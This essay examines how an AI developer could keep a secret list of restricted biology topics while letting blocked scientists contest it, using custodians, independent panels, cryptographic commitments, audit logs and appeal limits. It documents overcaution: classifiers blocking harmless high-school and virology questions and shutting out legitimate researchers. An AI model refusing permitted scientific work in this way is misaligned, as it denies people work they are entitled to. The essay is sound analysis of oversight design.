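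An AI developer could deposit its boundary on similar terms. Blocked users might see a short summary of the rule that affected them, specialists might see the entries in their own field, and a few reviewers might see the full reasons. This would be like the Frontier Model Forum's tier for trusted networks, except that an outside committee would decide who belongs. Declassification would suit a hazard boundary well because a developer can widen access later but cannot take back what it has disclosed.

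Microsoft published its account when the system opened, so the account does not include figures on how many requests the committee granted. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have released any since. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee admits most qualified scientists or hardly any.

### The bird flu papers

To Microsoft's knowledge, *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard. The US government tried to arrange something similar in 2011, after two research teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States had sent one to *Nature*.

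In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government intended to share those details with scientists and health officials who had a legitimate need for them.

Nobody found a workable way to restrict the details to vetted researchers. Someone would have had to hold the details, decide who qualified in dozens of countries and enforce the conditions, while two finished papers awaited publication. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recognised that such a system would be difficult to set up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reconsidered in March. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to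 publish Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The lack of an access system was one reason for this outcome. The revisions and new information had also changed the board's view of the risks and benefits.

A journal that faced the same problem today could send the details to a custodian that already has a committee, standard agreements and money. It might also face the problem less often, because the US policy of July 2026 on high-risk research limits federal funding for such work before it begins, according to a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026). The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop the work at every US institution, so a privately funded laboratory could still produce a paper like Fouchier's.

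The Paraphrase Project was also an easier case than the H5N1 papers because its researchers wanted to restrict their own material and designed the system before they published. The H5N1 teams had already written their papers when officials intervened. An AI developer's position is closer to the Paraphrase Project's, since the developer holds the list and can choose a custodian before anyone else sees an entry.

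Export rules could still complicate access for researchers in other countries. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. A US developer that wanted a European toxicologist to review its boundary might face similar rules.

### How many people can read a secret list

Each person who reads a secret list might leak it deliberately, through carelessness, or because their computer is hacked. If each reader independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the list in a given year, the probability that none of *n* readers leaks it that year is 0.995^*n*, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

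| Readers | Chance of a leak within a year | Danger points if they hold the list | Danger points if they also know which topic is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 39% | 4.0 | 22 |
| 500 | 92% | 9.2 | 51 |

The last two columns show what the misuser can expect on average, using the invented danger points from the earlier example. They are based on the pessimistic assumption that any leak reaches her.

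With ten readers, the misuser can expect about 0.6 points, the same as if the developer had published the four broad headings. But ten specialists can now dispute individual entries, which nobody can do from a heading. Because readers remember what they have read, the chance of a leak from the same ten people rises to 22% over five years, and the misuser can then expect about 2.3 points, slightly more than from the sixteen narrow headings.

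If the readers also know which topic the developer fears most, the danger in the first year is almost five times as high. Most reviewers don't need that ranking. For example, a toxicologist can judge whether topic 300 is harmless without knowing how it compares with topic 17.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and the risks are unlikely to be fully independent. Colleagues at one institute share computer systems, so a single break-in could expose several copies at once. If each person's own risk stays at 0.5%, this clustering makes a leak somewhere in the group less likely than the table shows. A custodian, however, adds a risk even when there are very few readers. A 1% yearly chance of a break-in at the custodian would raise the figure for ten readers from 4.9% to 5.8%.

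The developer could reduce the danger by dividing the list. Suppose that a hundred specialists work in ten groups of ten, and that each group sees only four of the 40 entries. The chance of a leak somewhere is still 39%, but only ten people know about topic 17, so the chance that it leaks is 4.9%. The developer would have to divide the entries carefully, because if the other three entries given to that group are on the public control list, a misuser who obtains all four can rule those three out and identify topic 17.

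Capability programmes can grow much larger than this because the developer can close the account of a member who misuses a hosted model, but it cannot take back an entry once someone has read it.

### Who is left out

A small group is better at keeping a secret, but limiting access to one leaves out most of the people whom the boundary affects. People can be excluded because of their nationality. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide almost five months after the US launch, and in September Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government to give foreign partners access to Mythos.

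Both companies also vet organisations, which is a problem for scientists who don't belong to one, such as a retired toxicologist or a researcher between jobs. Even a light check can exclude them. Carter and Butchello mention GISAID, a virus genome database that requires users to register with an institutional email address. They argue that anyone with a legitimate use should be able to qualify, "even under diverse circumstances".

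Anthropic is more flexible in computer security. Its Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, and people on individual subscription plans can apply for one of them. The company can therefore vet people without relying entirely on an employer. It may consider mistakes in biology more serious, which would be a good reason for the difference, but it doesn't give a reason in its announcements about the life sciences programme.

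An affiliation is also weak evidence of good intentions. In September, Anthropic described five cases of possible weapons-related biology. The users were all working scientists, so the company would have learned little from checking where they worked. A statement of purpose might not have helped much either, since some were studying toxins for largely therapeutic reasons.

Vetting will produce mistakes, and most of them will affect honest people. Suppose 10,000 researchers apply to a programme and ten of them plan to misuse their access. If the developer rejects nine of those ten but also 5% of everyone else, it turns away about 500 legitimate researchers and still admits one misuser. About 98% of the rejected applicants would be legitimate, so a programme of this size would need an appeal route even if its vetting were quite good.

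### When an outbreak begins

Exclusion does the most harm when a new disease appears, because many scientists need material that they had no reason to request before. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* raises this objection to the Biosecurity Data Levels. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it worked, and Moderna and BioNTech were soon using such findings to choose vaccine candidates. With access controls, they might have had to wait for a decision from a panel that had never met.

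Bloomfield and colleagues reply that their scheme allows an exception for outbreaks. The blog post's author agrees that rules made in advance are better than rules improvised in a crisis, and doesn't reject the scheme. But the author points out that scientists would need the exception just when the case for restricting data about the virus is strongest.

Vetting people before an outbreak would avoid part of the delay, because an organisation that already belongs to a programme doesn't need a new decision when a virus appears. For example, OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemic diseases. Early vetting would not help the many scientists who change fields in an emergency, as they did in 2020.

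For vetted researchers, a developer could promise that restrictions on a newly discovered virus would lapse after, say, three days unless its review panel voted to keep them. A slow panel would then cause too much access instead of too little, so the promise would make sense only for the less dangerous material.

### The developer as gatekeeper

A developer that vets biologists may also compete with them. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, reports that Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company said in June that it would do early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, and it has reportedly bought a biotech startup for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery.

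A small company working on a rare disease might therefore have to ask a future rival for access to Mythos. It would presumably have to describe its project, and Anthropic would by default keep its prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic is developing a system that would leave this data on the customer's own infrastructure, which would remove part of the problem. The Reuters story contains no sign that Anthropic has treated a competitor unfairly. If it did, the applicant would struggle to prove it without published criteria, and Anthropic's announcements do not mention an independent body to hear the complaint.

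Access to the boundary creates a different conflict of interest. A developer that chose its own reviewers could pick those who already agreed with it, and a reviewer who hoped to be invited back would have a reason to soften criticism. IBBIS offers some protection against this because its committee, rather than Microsoft, reviews requests. The endowment also helps, because Microsoft cannot threaten to withhold future funding over a decision it dislikes. An AI developer that wanted credible critics could fund a custodian in the same way and let it choose the reviewers.

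### Arguing from evidence that others cannot see

The scientists who receive the Paraphrase Project's material sign non-disclosure terms, and a developer would want terms at least as strict for anyone who reads its list. Broad terms could prevent the people who know most about the boundary's mistakes from discussing them. For example, a toxicologist who hasn't seen the list can publish an article guessing that the developer restricts topic 300 and explaining why it should not. After she signs and reads the list, she may have to stop making that argument, because readers would take her guess as confirmation that the topic is restricted.

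Narrower terms would let her publish a verdict without naming entries. She could write that she had read all 40 and found six unjustified. The public would learn that something was wrong, without any particular topic becoming easier to guess. The terms could also give the developer a fixed number of days to check her article for hazardous details, but no power to remove criticism.

METR and SecureBio have already read parts of an Anthropic risk report that the public could not see. METR's review gave readers an outsider's opinion and some idea of how much they had to take on trust. But both groups were reviewing a risk assessment, not representing scientists whose requests Anthropic had blocked.

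British courts have a closer equivalent. Since 1997, the United Kingdom has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates in some cases where the government relies on secret evidence, at first in deportation cases involving national security. The advocate reads the evidence and argues for the affected person in a closed hearing. After reading it, she generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person. Without permission, she can still point out that the evidence is weak or contradictory, but she can't ask the person about it, even though they might have an innocent explanation.

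In 2009, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited how much the government could withhold in cases about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. The government had to give a suspect a summary of the allegations, which lawyers call a gist, with enough information for him to instruct his advocate effectively, even if the sources and details stayed secret.

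A developer could adapt the arrangement for the vaccine researcher. The researcher would first write down everything she considered relevant, including the purpose of her experiment and which textbooks already covered topic 17. A virologist with access to the boundary would then read the entry and the reasons for it, and argue the researcher's case before someone who could change the rule. As a specialist, the virologist might think of objections that a lawyer would miss, but she still could not ask the researcher about a hidden connection between topic 17 and something more dangerous.

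A gist would solve part of that problem. The developer might tell the researcher that it restricts topic 17 because of what the topic makes possible in combination with other work, not because of her experiment. She could then explain why the combination would fail, or suggest a narrower rule that blocked only the combination. The gist would still confirm that topic 17 is on the list, so a developer could not safely send it to every blocked user. But OpenAI and Anthropic already vet scientists before unlocking a model for them, and could offer gists to the same people. Each scientist who received one would be another possible source of a leak, but only for the entry she had asked about.

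## Cryptographic commitments to a fixed list

A virologist who argues the vaccine researcher's case can read the entry for topic 17, but she cannot tell when the developer wrote it. The classifier may have blocked the researcher's request by mistake, and the developer may have added the topic afterwards to justify it. If the developer had published a cryptographic commitment to its list in January, she could check whether the list included the entry then.

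### How a commitment works

A commitment relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a text of any length into a short value. The widely used hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same value, but changing a single comma gives an unrelated value. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the value to the text, or to find two texts with the same value.

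A developer would use the function as follows:

1. It writes out its list of 40 topics.
2. It draws a random value of 256 bits and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the random value to the list, hashes the two together and publishes the result, which is the commitment.
4. Later, it opens the commitment by revealing the list and the random value, either to everyone or to one reviewer. Whoever receives them can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

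The commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a different list and random value that produce the same hash. It is hiding if someone who sees only the hash learns nothing about the list.

The commitment hides the topics only if the developer includes the random value when hashing. If the developer publishes 40 plain hashes instead, one for each topic, a misuser can hash all 1,000 candidate topics on a laptop in well under a second and find all 40 matches. The developer will then have revealed the full 238 bits.

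A single plain hash of the whole list would be harder to reverse, because there are 2^238 possible lists. But an outsider who suspects that the developer copied a rival's list can hash that list and find out immediately. If she correctly assumes that the developer restricts all 30 publicly controlled topics, she has about 2^77 lists left to try, which is within reach of the largest computing operations. If the hash also includes a secret 256-bit random value, she can't confirm even a correct guess about the list without guessing that value too.

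### Opening one entry

With a single hash, the developer would have to show the virologist all 40 entries to prove that topic 17 was one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer adds 24 dummy entries to bring the total to 64, so that the hashes pair off evenly, and hashes each entry together with its own random value. It then hashes the 64 results in pairs, hashes those 32 results in pairs, and continues until only one value is left. The developer publishes this value, called the root.

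To open the entry for topic 17, the developer reveals its text, its random value and six other hashes (192 bytes in total), one for each level of the tree. The virologist recomputes the root from these values. If it matches the published root, topic 17 was on the list. She learns nothing about the content of the other 39 entries.

Each entry needs its own random value. Otherwise, the virologist could use the value she received to test every other topic. The developer should also shuffle the entries before building the tree. If they were in numerical order, an opening would reveal how many restricted topics have numbers below 17.

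Because entries can be opened one at a time, a reviewer can also check a sample. If eight of the 40 entries are unjustified, a reviewer who draws entries at random until she has seen ten real ones has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and 30 entries remain hidden from her. The developer could also publicly open the 30 entries that are on the public control list. This would show everyone that the root covers a real list, without giving the misuser in the numbered example any extra danger points.

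### Proving that a topic is absent

A toxicologist may want proof that topic 300 is not on the list. *Primary-Secondary-Resolver Membership Proof*, a paper on the internet's address lookup system, calls proofs of membership easy and proofs of non-membership "trickier". The developer can prove that a topic is listed by opening its entry, but an unlisted topic has no entry to open.

The developer can commit separately to a label, "restricted" or "permitted", for each of the 1,000 numbered topics, and then open the commitment for topic 300. This doesn't work when people ask about unnumbered topics.

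*An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) describes a more general method. The owner of a list sorts the hashes of its entries and commits to each pair of neighbours. To prove that topic 300 is not on the list, the owner reveals the two neighbouring hashes that topic 300's hash falls between. But these are the hashes of two topics that are on the list. If they are plain hashes, a misuser can match them against the 1,000 candidates, and as few as 20 proofs could expose all 40 topics.

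Cryptographers invented zero-knowledge sets to remove this leak. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the formal definition in *Verifiable Member and Order Queries on a List in Zero-Knowledge* (2014), the owner of a set first publishes a short commitment to it. The owner can then prove whether any given item belongs to the set without revealing anything about the other items.

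The answers still leak information. A developer that proved absence on request would have to refuse when someone asked about a restricted topic, such as topic 17, and the refusal would reveal the restriction. Someone who asked about all 1,000 topics would recover the whole list. Even a single proof that topic 300 is absent could help an expert misuser working on that topic. The developer would therefore have to decide in advance which topics it was willing to prove absent, such as those on a standard undergraduate syllabus.

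### Secret lists of illegal images

The closest fully designed system of this kind uses a secret list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Online services hash users' files and compare the results with the list, which they keep secret so that people cannot use it to avoid detection. In 2021, Apple proposed a version that would work on encrypted photos, and critics worried that governments would press the company to add political material to a list that nobody could inspect. With a biological boundary, the worry might be that a developer would quietly add topics for commercial reasons.

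Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three checks that the public could use without seeing the list:

- Outside groups certify that they approve the list.
- The operator proves that particular lawful content is not on it.
- Users whose files the system wrongly matched eventually find out.

Scheffler and Mayer (2023) add in *SoK*, a survey of moderation methods for encrypted services, that the groups would use a threshold signature, which is valid only if a minimum number of them take part. The delayed notice would also go to users whose files were correctly matched.

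Certification would be harder for a biological list. The child safety groups supply the hashes, so they learn little by certifying the list, and the law defines which images are illegal. A developer would have to show its biological list to biosecurity groups. If ten people at each of five groups read it, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 22%, using the earlier assumption of 0.5% per reader. These groups would also have no legal definition to apply, so two of them might disagree in good faith about topic 17.

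Delayed notice could be useful when a developer wants to hide a safeguard from people who might probe it. Anthropic gave this reason for hiding Fable 5's limits on AI development. If users learned after 30 days that the limits had affected their answers, they could still complain, but anyone probing the safeguard would have to wait a month for each result. Fable 5's biology classifier does not need a delay because it already notifies users immediately.

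Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient, and measurements of related systems suggest that the overhead would be small. In *A BUD You Can Count On* (2026), membership proofs ranged from about 453 bytes to 12 kilobytes, and 99% of the checks on their chains of hashes took at most 146 microseconds. Checking joint signatures from 67 of 100 signers added about 0.65 milliseconds. *ShadowPath* (2026) measured zero-knowledge proofs about the status of digital credentials, and its faster version took 0.37 seconds to produce a 388-byte proof. These systems prove different statements from the ones a developer would need to prove, so the figures are only a rough guide.

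Technical work on such systems has mostly neglected the people they affect. Scheffler and Mayer found 82 designs in which users had to rely on a promise or on information held by the operator. About half mentioned a need for transparency, but only four made concrete proposals for it. They also found that notice and appeal had received very little attention. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list or the system that applies it.

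### Blocklists and DNA orders

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives more attention to complaints. It describes a design by Google researchers that lets a phone check links or files against a secret blocklist without revealing them to the company that runs the list. Each entry carries the signature of the organisation that supplied it, and Merkle proofs show that every device is using the same list.

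When something matches an entry on the list, the user receives a proof that she can give to a journalist, a judge or anyone else she trusts. Whoever receives it can verify her complaint using only public information, while a few privileged auditors can examine the whole list. Under a similar system, the vaccine researcher could prove to a professional society that topic 17 is on the list. But if she published the proof, she would confirm to misusers that the topic is listed. Publishing one entry from a list of fraudulent websites does much less harm. A developer could reduce the risk of disclosure by issuing proofs that convince only a named reviewer, which cryptographers know how to construct.

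SecureDNA, which checks DNA orders for known biological hazards, protects a list much more like an AI developer's. Customers don't want to reveal their orders, and publishing the hazard database would be dangerous. Plain hashes would fail here for the same reason as in the numbered example. SecureDNA therefore scrambles each piece of DNA with a secret key split among several servers, so nobody can test candidate sequences on their own.

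According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), the system can also use the number and pattern of matches to detect attempts to map the database. Laboratories can get exemption tokens for hazards that their local biosafety authority has approved. An AI developer could similarly lift individual restrictions for a vetted researcher instead of giving her a generally less restricted model.

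SecureDNA has been running since late 2022, which shows that a secret list of biological hazards can be used every day without being published. But *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found weaknesses in how the system's parts authenticate one another. SecureDNA also has an easier matching problem than a chatbot, because a DNA order is a string of letters that a computer can compare with other strings, while a question about a listed topic can be worded in many ways.

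### One rule for everyone

An operator that keeps its list secret could use a different list for each person. Goel, Miao and colleagues point out in *PICS* that even private matching systems designed to resist cheating allow this, because their security guarantees cover one session at a time. They therefore designed a system in which the parties commit to their lists and reuse them across sessions.

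*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) uses the term "procedural regularity" for the broader goal that a decision-maker should apply the same rule to everyone and should not choose it with a particular person in mind. The decision-maker commits to the rule before any cases arrive. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces that result from the person's information. The person can then check that she was treated under the same rule as everyone else without seeing it.

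This would help with complaints about consistency. If the vaccine researcher and a colleague each had a valid proof for the same committed rule, they could confirm that it was applied to both of them without reading each other's chats. They would still have to find out whether the rule itself treats people differently depending on their kind of access.

Producing such a proof for a large classifier would take far more computation than running the classifier. The developer could use less computation by committing to the classifier and to a log of its decisions, then letting an auditor rerun a random sample. If the developer had used a different classifier for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those decisions about 95% of the time.

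An auditor would have to sample from all of the model's conversations. A commitment to Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers would have remained valid while the classifiers were off for contractors' chats, and an auditor who sampled only the classifiers' decisions would have missed those chats.

*Trust but Verify* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar gap in transport data. In its design, a ride-hailing company commits to its trip records and answers a city's questions with zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs show that the answers follow from the committed records, but the company could have committed to false records. This concern was realistic because such companies had used software called Greyball to hide their activity from authorities. The design therefore also uses evidence that the company does not control, including rider reports and road traffic measurements.

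Blocked users could have the same role for an AI developer as the riders. Each block could come with a receipt that lets the user check later that her block appears in the committed log. The receipt could also contain a commitment to the reason the system recorded at the time. The user would not learn the reason immediately, but the developer could not replace it with a better one after she complained.

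### What a commitment does not settle

If including topic 17 was a mistake in January, a commitment makes it easier to prove that the topic is still on the list, but does not correct the mistake. Of the five conditions for contestability, a commitment helps mainly with evidence. The vaccine researcher would still need to be told about the restriction, and someone would have to read her argument and answer it. Until the developer opens the commitment, outsiders also cannot tell whether the published value is a hash of the list or of some unrelated text.

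A hash is also poorly suited to the kind of boundary a chatbot enforces, because hashing two descriptions of topic 17 that differ by one word gives unrelated results. Image-matching services avoid this problem with perceptual hashes, which are designed so that similar images can still match. Scheffler and Mayer note that these are harder to evade than exact hashes but produce many more false matches. For questions about biology, the developer's classifier already recognises different wordings, but its boundary is imprecise.

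A proof that topic 300 is not on the list therefore does not guarantee that the toxicologist will get an answer. The classifier may block her request because it falls inside the safety margin, or by mistake. The proof would still strengthen her complaint, because the developer could no longer claim that topic 300 itself was restricted. She could then ask the developer to narrow the margin or retrain the classifier.

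Thomas and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting their blocklist to harmful content that someone has already identified. They leave out new content because recognising it often requires a classifier, looser matching or human review. A developer could likewise commit to the exact names on its list, but the commitment would cover only a small part of what its safeguards do.

### What else a developer could commit to

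Besides the itemized list, a developer could commit to other forms of the boundary, such as its classifier constitution, the classifier's weights, or a test set of sample requests labelled with the intended verdicts. The uses below are hypothetical, because the systems described above were built for other purposes.

| Committed object | What a reviewer could check after an opening | What could still be wrong |
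|---|---|---|
| Itemized list | Topic 17 was restricted before the complaint | The classifier may block topics that are not listed |
| Classifier constitution | The rule quoted to a user was in force when the classifier blocked her | The classifier may not have learned the rule accurately |
| Classifier weights | The developer has kept the same classifier | The classifier may be inaccurate or switched off |
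| Labelled test set | The developer chose the test cases before it saw the results | The cases may not resemble real requests |

A Merkle tree with one entry per rule would suit the constitution. The developer could show a teacher whom the classifier had blocked the exemption for classroom explanations, and prove that it was in force on the day of the block, while keeping the other rules secret. The exemption would be useful evidence for her even if the classifier had misapplied it.

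The developer can easily commit to the weights by publishing a hash of the file, which identifies the classifier exactly because changing even one weight changes the hash. But the developer could not safely open the commitment by publishing the file itself, because a misuser could then run the classifier as often as she liked without the developer noticing. The developer could show the weights to an auditor, who would still have to test the classifier with requests.

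The labelled test set fits a fuzzy boundary best because it measures what the classifier does. Suppose the developer writes 2,000 sample requests, labels each "allowed" or "blocked", and publishes the root before it trains the classifier. An auditor later picks 400 at random, and the developer opens them and runs them through the classifier. If the classifier matches the labels on 95% of the sample, its accuracy on the full set is probably within about two percentage points of that. The developer cannot drop the cases that went badly, because it committed to them before it knew the results.

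The developer would have to keep the test requests out of the training data. It should also use each request only once, since it could tune the classifier to requests that an auditor has already opened. The set would therefore last for five audits.

Outsiders could write some of the test cases. A society of toxicologists might supply 200 ordinary requests from its members' work, label them all "allowed" and sign them. The developer would add them to the committed set and later report how many the classifier had blocked. The toxicologists would not need to see the list, which would avoid the leak risk of certification. The error rate would also reflect their view of what is harmless instead of the developer's. If the society included a request on topic 17, the developer could reject it but could not tell the toxicologists why. It could publish only the total number of rejections, so that critics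 could see whether they were common.

### A public log of revisions

Developers revise their boundaries, so a single commitment soon goes out of date. If Anthropic had committed to every version of its constitution for Fable 5, it would have published one value at the launch in June 2026 and another for the revision in August. A user blocked in July could insist that a reviewer judge her complaint by the June version.

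A developer could cheat by committing to twelve different lists and later opening whichever one suited its argument, or by showing different commitments to different people. To prevent this, it could put every commitment in a public append-only log, where each new record includes a hash that depends on all the earlier ones. Anyone who had kept an old copy would notice if the developer changed or deleted a record.

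Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates, through a system called Certificate Transparency. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) describes a version that can prove that a newer log extends an older one. It can also prove that a certificate is absent, using a 512-bit proof that takes an estimated 3.06 milliseconds to check. The same tools could show that a developer's June record was still in place in November. But a developer who showed conflicting logs to different people could be caught only if those people compared their copies, so at least a few outside organisations would have to keep comparing theirs.

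The dates in a log can hint at what is on the list. If a developer added a record the day after a paper appeared, a misuser might conclude that the paper described something worth restricting. The developer could prevent this by adding a record on the first of every month, with fresh random values, whether or not the list had changed. An urgent change could still take effect immediately, but the log would not show it until the next monthly record, so users blocked in the meantime would have to wait for proof.

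A developer could also prove limits on how its list had changed. Scheffler and Mayer mention a method by Bartusek and colleagues that lets anyone check that a secret list does not exceed a certain size. In the numbered example, the developer could prove that it had never restricted more than 40 topics. It could use another zero-knowledge proof to show that every topic on its November list was also on its June list. Outsiders could then be sure that the list had not expanded into new areas, but they still could not tell how many requests the classifier would block.

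An old commitment is useful only if the developer can still open it. If a developer logged a commitment in 2026 to the unredacted safety framework that California requires it to keep, an official who demanded the text in 2030 could check that it was the original. The developer would also need to have kept the random value used in the commitment, because without it the official could not reproduce the published hash, even from the correct text.

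## What happens when designs are combined

A commitment can fix a list, but someone still has to hear appeals and decide which entries to reveal. A developer that wants people to be able to contest the boundary will therefore have to combine several designs, and a misuser can piece together what she learns from each.

In the numbered example, suppose the developer answers appeals by saying whether a topic is on the restricted list. If nothing else is public, an answer about a random topic gives 0.24 bits of information on average. If the developer has also named the four categories that contain all 40 restricted topics, each topic in those categories has a 20% chance of being listed, and the first answer about one gives 0.72 bits on average. Fifty appeals on random topics would confirm about two restricted topics without the category names, or about ten if the topics were chosen at random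 from the named categories.

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, studied what happens when an adversary observes the same secret several times. One of their examples is Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication. If a connection breaks, the sender has to run the protocol again, and each run leaks more about who she is. They used the leakage of the separate parts to derive upper bounds on the total leakage.

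These bounds assume that one observation doesn't influence the next. Appeals break this assumption because someone who has read the headings will use them to choose her question. The headings make appeals more revealing only because they help her ask better questions. If she asked about random topics from the full thousand, the average answer would carry only 0.14 bits, since she would already know the answer for 800 of them.

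### Who collects the answers

With the four headings public, the misuser can expect 0.6 danger points. If the developer also published its answers to 50 random appeals under those headings, she would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one restricted topic not on the public control list. She could then expect about 9.5 points, almost as many as the full list would give her.

The misuser gains much less if the developer sends each answer only to the person who appealed. If all 50 appellants are honest and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking her answer, the misuser's expectation rises by only about 0.1 points, so most of the danger comes from letting one person collect many answers.

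Fable 5 users also learn something before they appeal, because Anthropic notifies them of every fallback. The safety margin makes these notices less informative. For example, if the classifier blocks all 40 restricted topics and half of the 160 permitted topics under the same headings, a block raises the chance that a topic is restricted from 20% to only 33%.

A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic questions to Fable 5, apparently before the August revision. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The sample is small, but someone planning misuse could hardly have located the restricted topics from blocks like these.

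An appeals process that tells users whether a rule or the margin caused their block would remove this protection. It would also attract the most revealing questions, because people appeal only after a block. In the example above, 50 answers to blocked users would confirm about 17 restricted topics instead of 10.

### Remedies and their cost to honest appellants

The simplest remedy is to limit how many appeals each person can make. One appeal on a topic that is under the headings but not on the public control list raises a misuser's expectation from 0.6 to 1.1 danger points, and five appeals raise it to 3.1. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the key servers of the DNA screening system SecureDNA handle only as many queries as the maximum plausible rate of DNA synthesis requires. A developer could likewise base its limit on what honest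 researchers need, but their needs vary. A vaccine project might touch eight restricted topics, and a researcher with one appeal a year would have to choose among them.

Limits also require identity checks, since a misuser with five accounts could otherwise make five appeals. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* found that SecureDNA's query limits were vulnerable because its servers could not reliably verify who was sending queries. A later version of the software fixed this.

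The checks take time. Anthropic asks applicants to its cybersecurity programme for proof of identity, a description of their work and a statement about their security controls, and aims to reply within seven business days. Checks can also fail. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that some of the blocked researchers had concealed their locations and what they were working on. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reported that the US government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

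A developer could also answer appeals in batches, for example once a quarter. Each answer would reveal as much as before, but a misuser would have to wait three months before using it to choose her next question. An honest researcher might wait just as long for a decision that takes an afternoon to make, and during an outbreak the answer could come too late to be useful.

The most protective remedy is to reply without saying whether the topic is listed. This is how the US government used to handle complaints about its No Fly List, which bars people from boarding flights. The Congressional Research Service's *The No Fly List* (2014) described a policy of never confirming or denying that someone was listed. The government reviewed complaints internally, and a court could then examine the case in private without the traveller, who had no opportunity to contest her alleged listing.

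The government changed the procedure in April 2015, during a lawsuit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *No Fly List*, the new procedure applied to US persons who had bought a ticket and been denied boarding. They could now learn their status and get an unclassified summary of the reasons, although The Intercept (2015) noted that officials could still withhold this information to protect national security or law enforcement. In its *Opinion and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the revised procedures satisfied "in principle" most of the due-process requirements it had set in 2014.

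An AI developer has a better reason to refuse confirmation than the government had. Confirming that one traveller is on the No Fly List tells other people little about their own status, but confirming topic 17's status would help any misuser who heard about it. Travellers must also have been denied boarding before they can ask, which discourages casual enquiries, whereas anyone can type a question into a chatbot.

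The developer could let the vaccine researcher through without saying whether topic 17 was listed. But refusals would then reveal which topics were listed, unless the developer also refused some people whose topics it permits or sent everyone the same empty reply.

### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) offer a general way to think about such choices in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

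They divide the problem into five components, which have rough equivalents for a hazard boundary:

- **Input privacy** means that people can process information without seeing it. An auditor could run a test of the classifier without reading the list.
- **Output privacy** means that recipients cannot work backwards from a result to the secret. Appeal statistics need this property.
- **Input verification** means that recipients can check where information came from. A commitment lets them check which list the developer had in January.
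- **Output verification** means that they can check how someone processed it. An auditor could check that the developer applied the same list to everyone.
- **Flow governance** determines who can change the rules. The developer and a panel might both have to agree before anyone opens an entry, as with a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

Trask and colleagues also describe three obstacles. In the copy problem, someone who has received information can pass it on, as a panel member could after reading the list. In the bundling problem, sharing one fact means revealing others, as when a person shows a whole driving licence to prove her age. A commitment largely solves this if the developer can open it one entry at a time. In the recursive oversight problem, an overseer could also misuse the secret, so someone has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues think cryptography can help, because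 it lets auditors check some properties of information they never see. It can help less when a panel has to decide whether topic 17 is dangerous, because the members need to read the entry.

The framework deliberately leaves open which flows of information are desirable. Trask and colleagues warn that a system's designers may have different ideals from its users. A developer could implement all five components perfectly and still protect a mistaken entry.

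### Five layers

The following hypothetical arrangement combines parts that exist or have been proposed elsewhere, but nobody appears to have proposed the whole arrangement for an AI developer.

| Layer | Who learns what | What it helps people challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Public categories and procedure | Everyone learns the four headings, the panel's members and its rules | The procedure, and rules that are obviously too broad |
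| Committed list | Everyone can see the 30 entries on the public control list and a monthly commitment that hides the other ten | Consistency over time |
| Independent panel | Ten members read all 40 entries and the reasons; appellants learn the outcome, and vetted ones get a summary of the reasons | Single decisions, rules, and consistency between users |
| Appeal statistics | Everyone learns yearly totals for each broad field | The procedure, and consistency between fields |
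| Scheduled openings | Everyone learns which entries the panel no longer considers hazardous, and why the developer restricted them | Past rules, and the procedure behind them |

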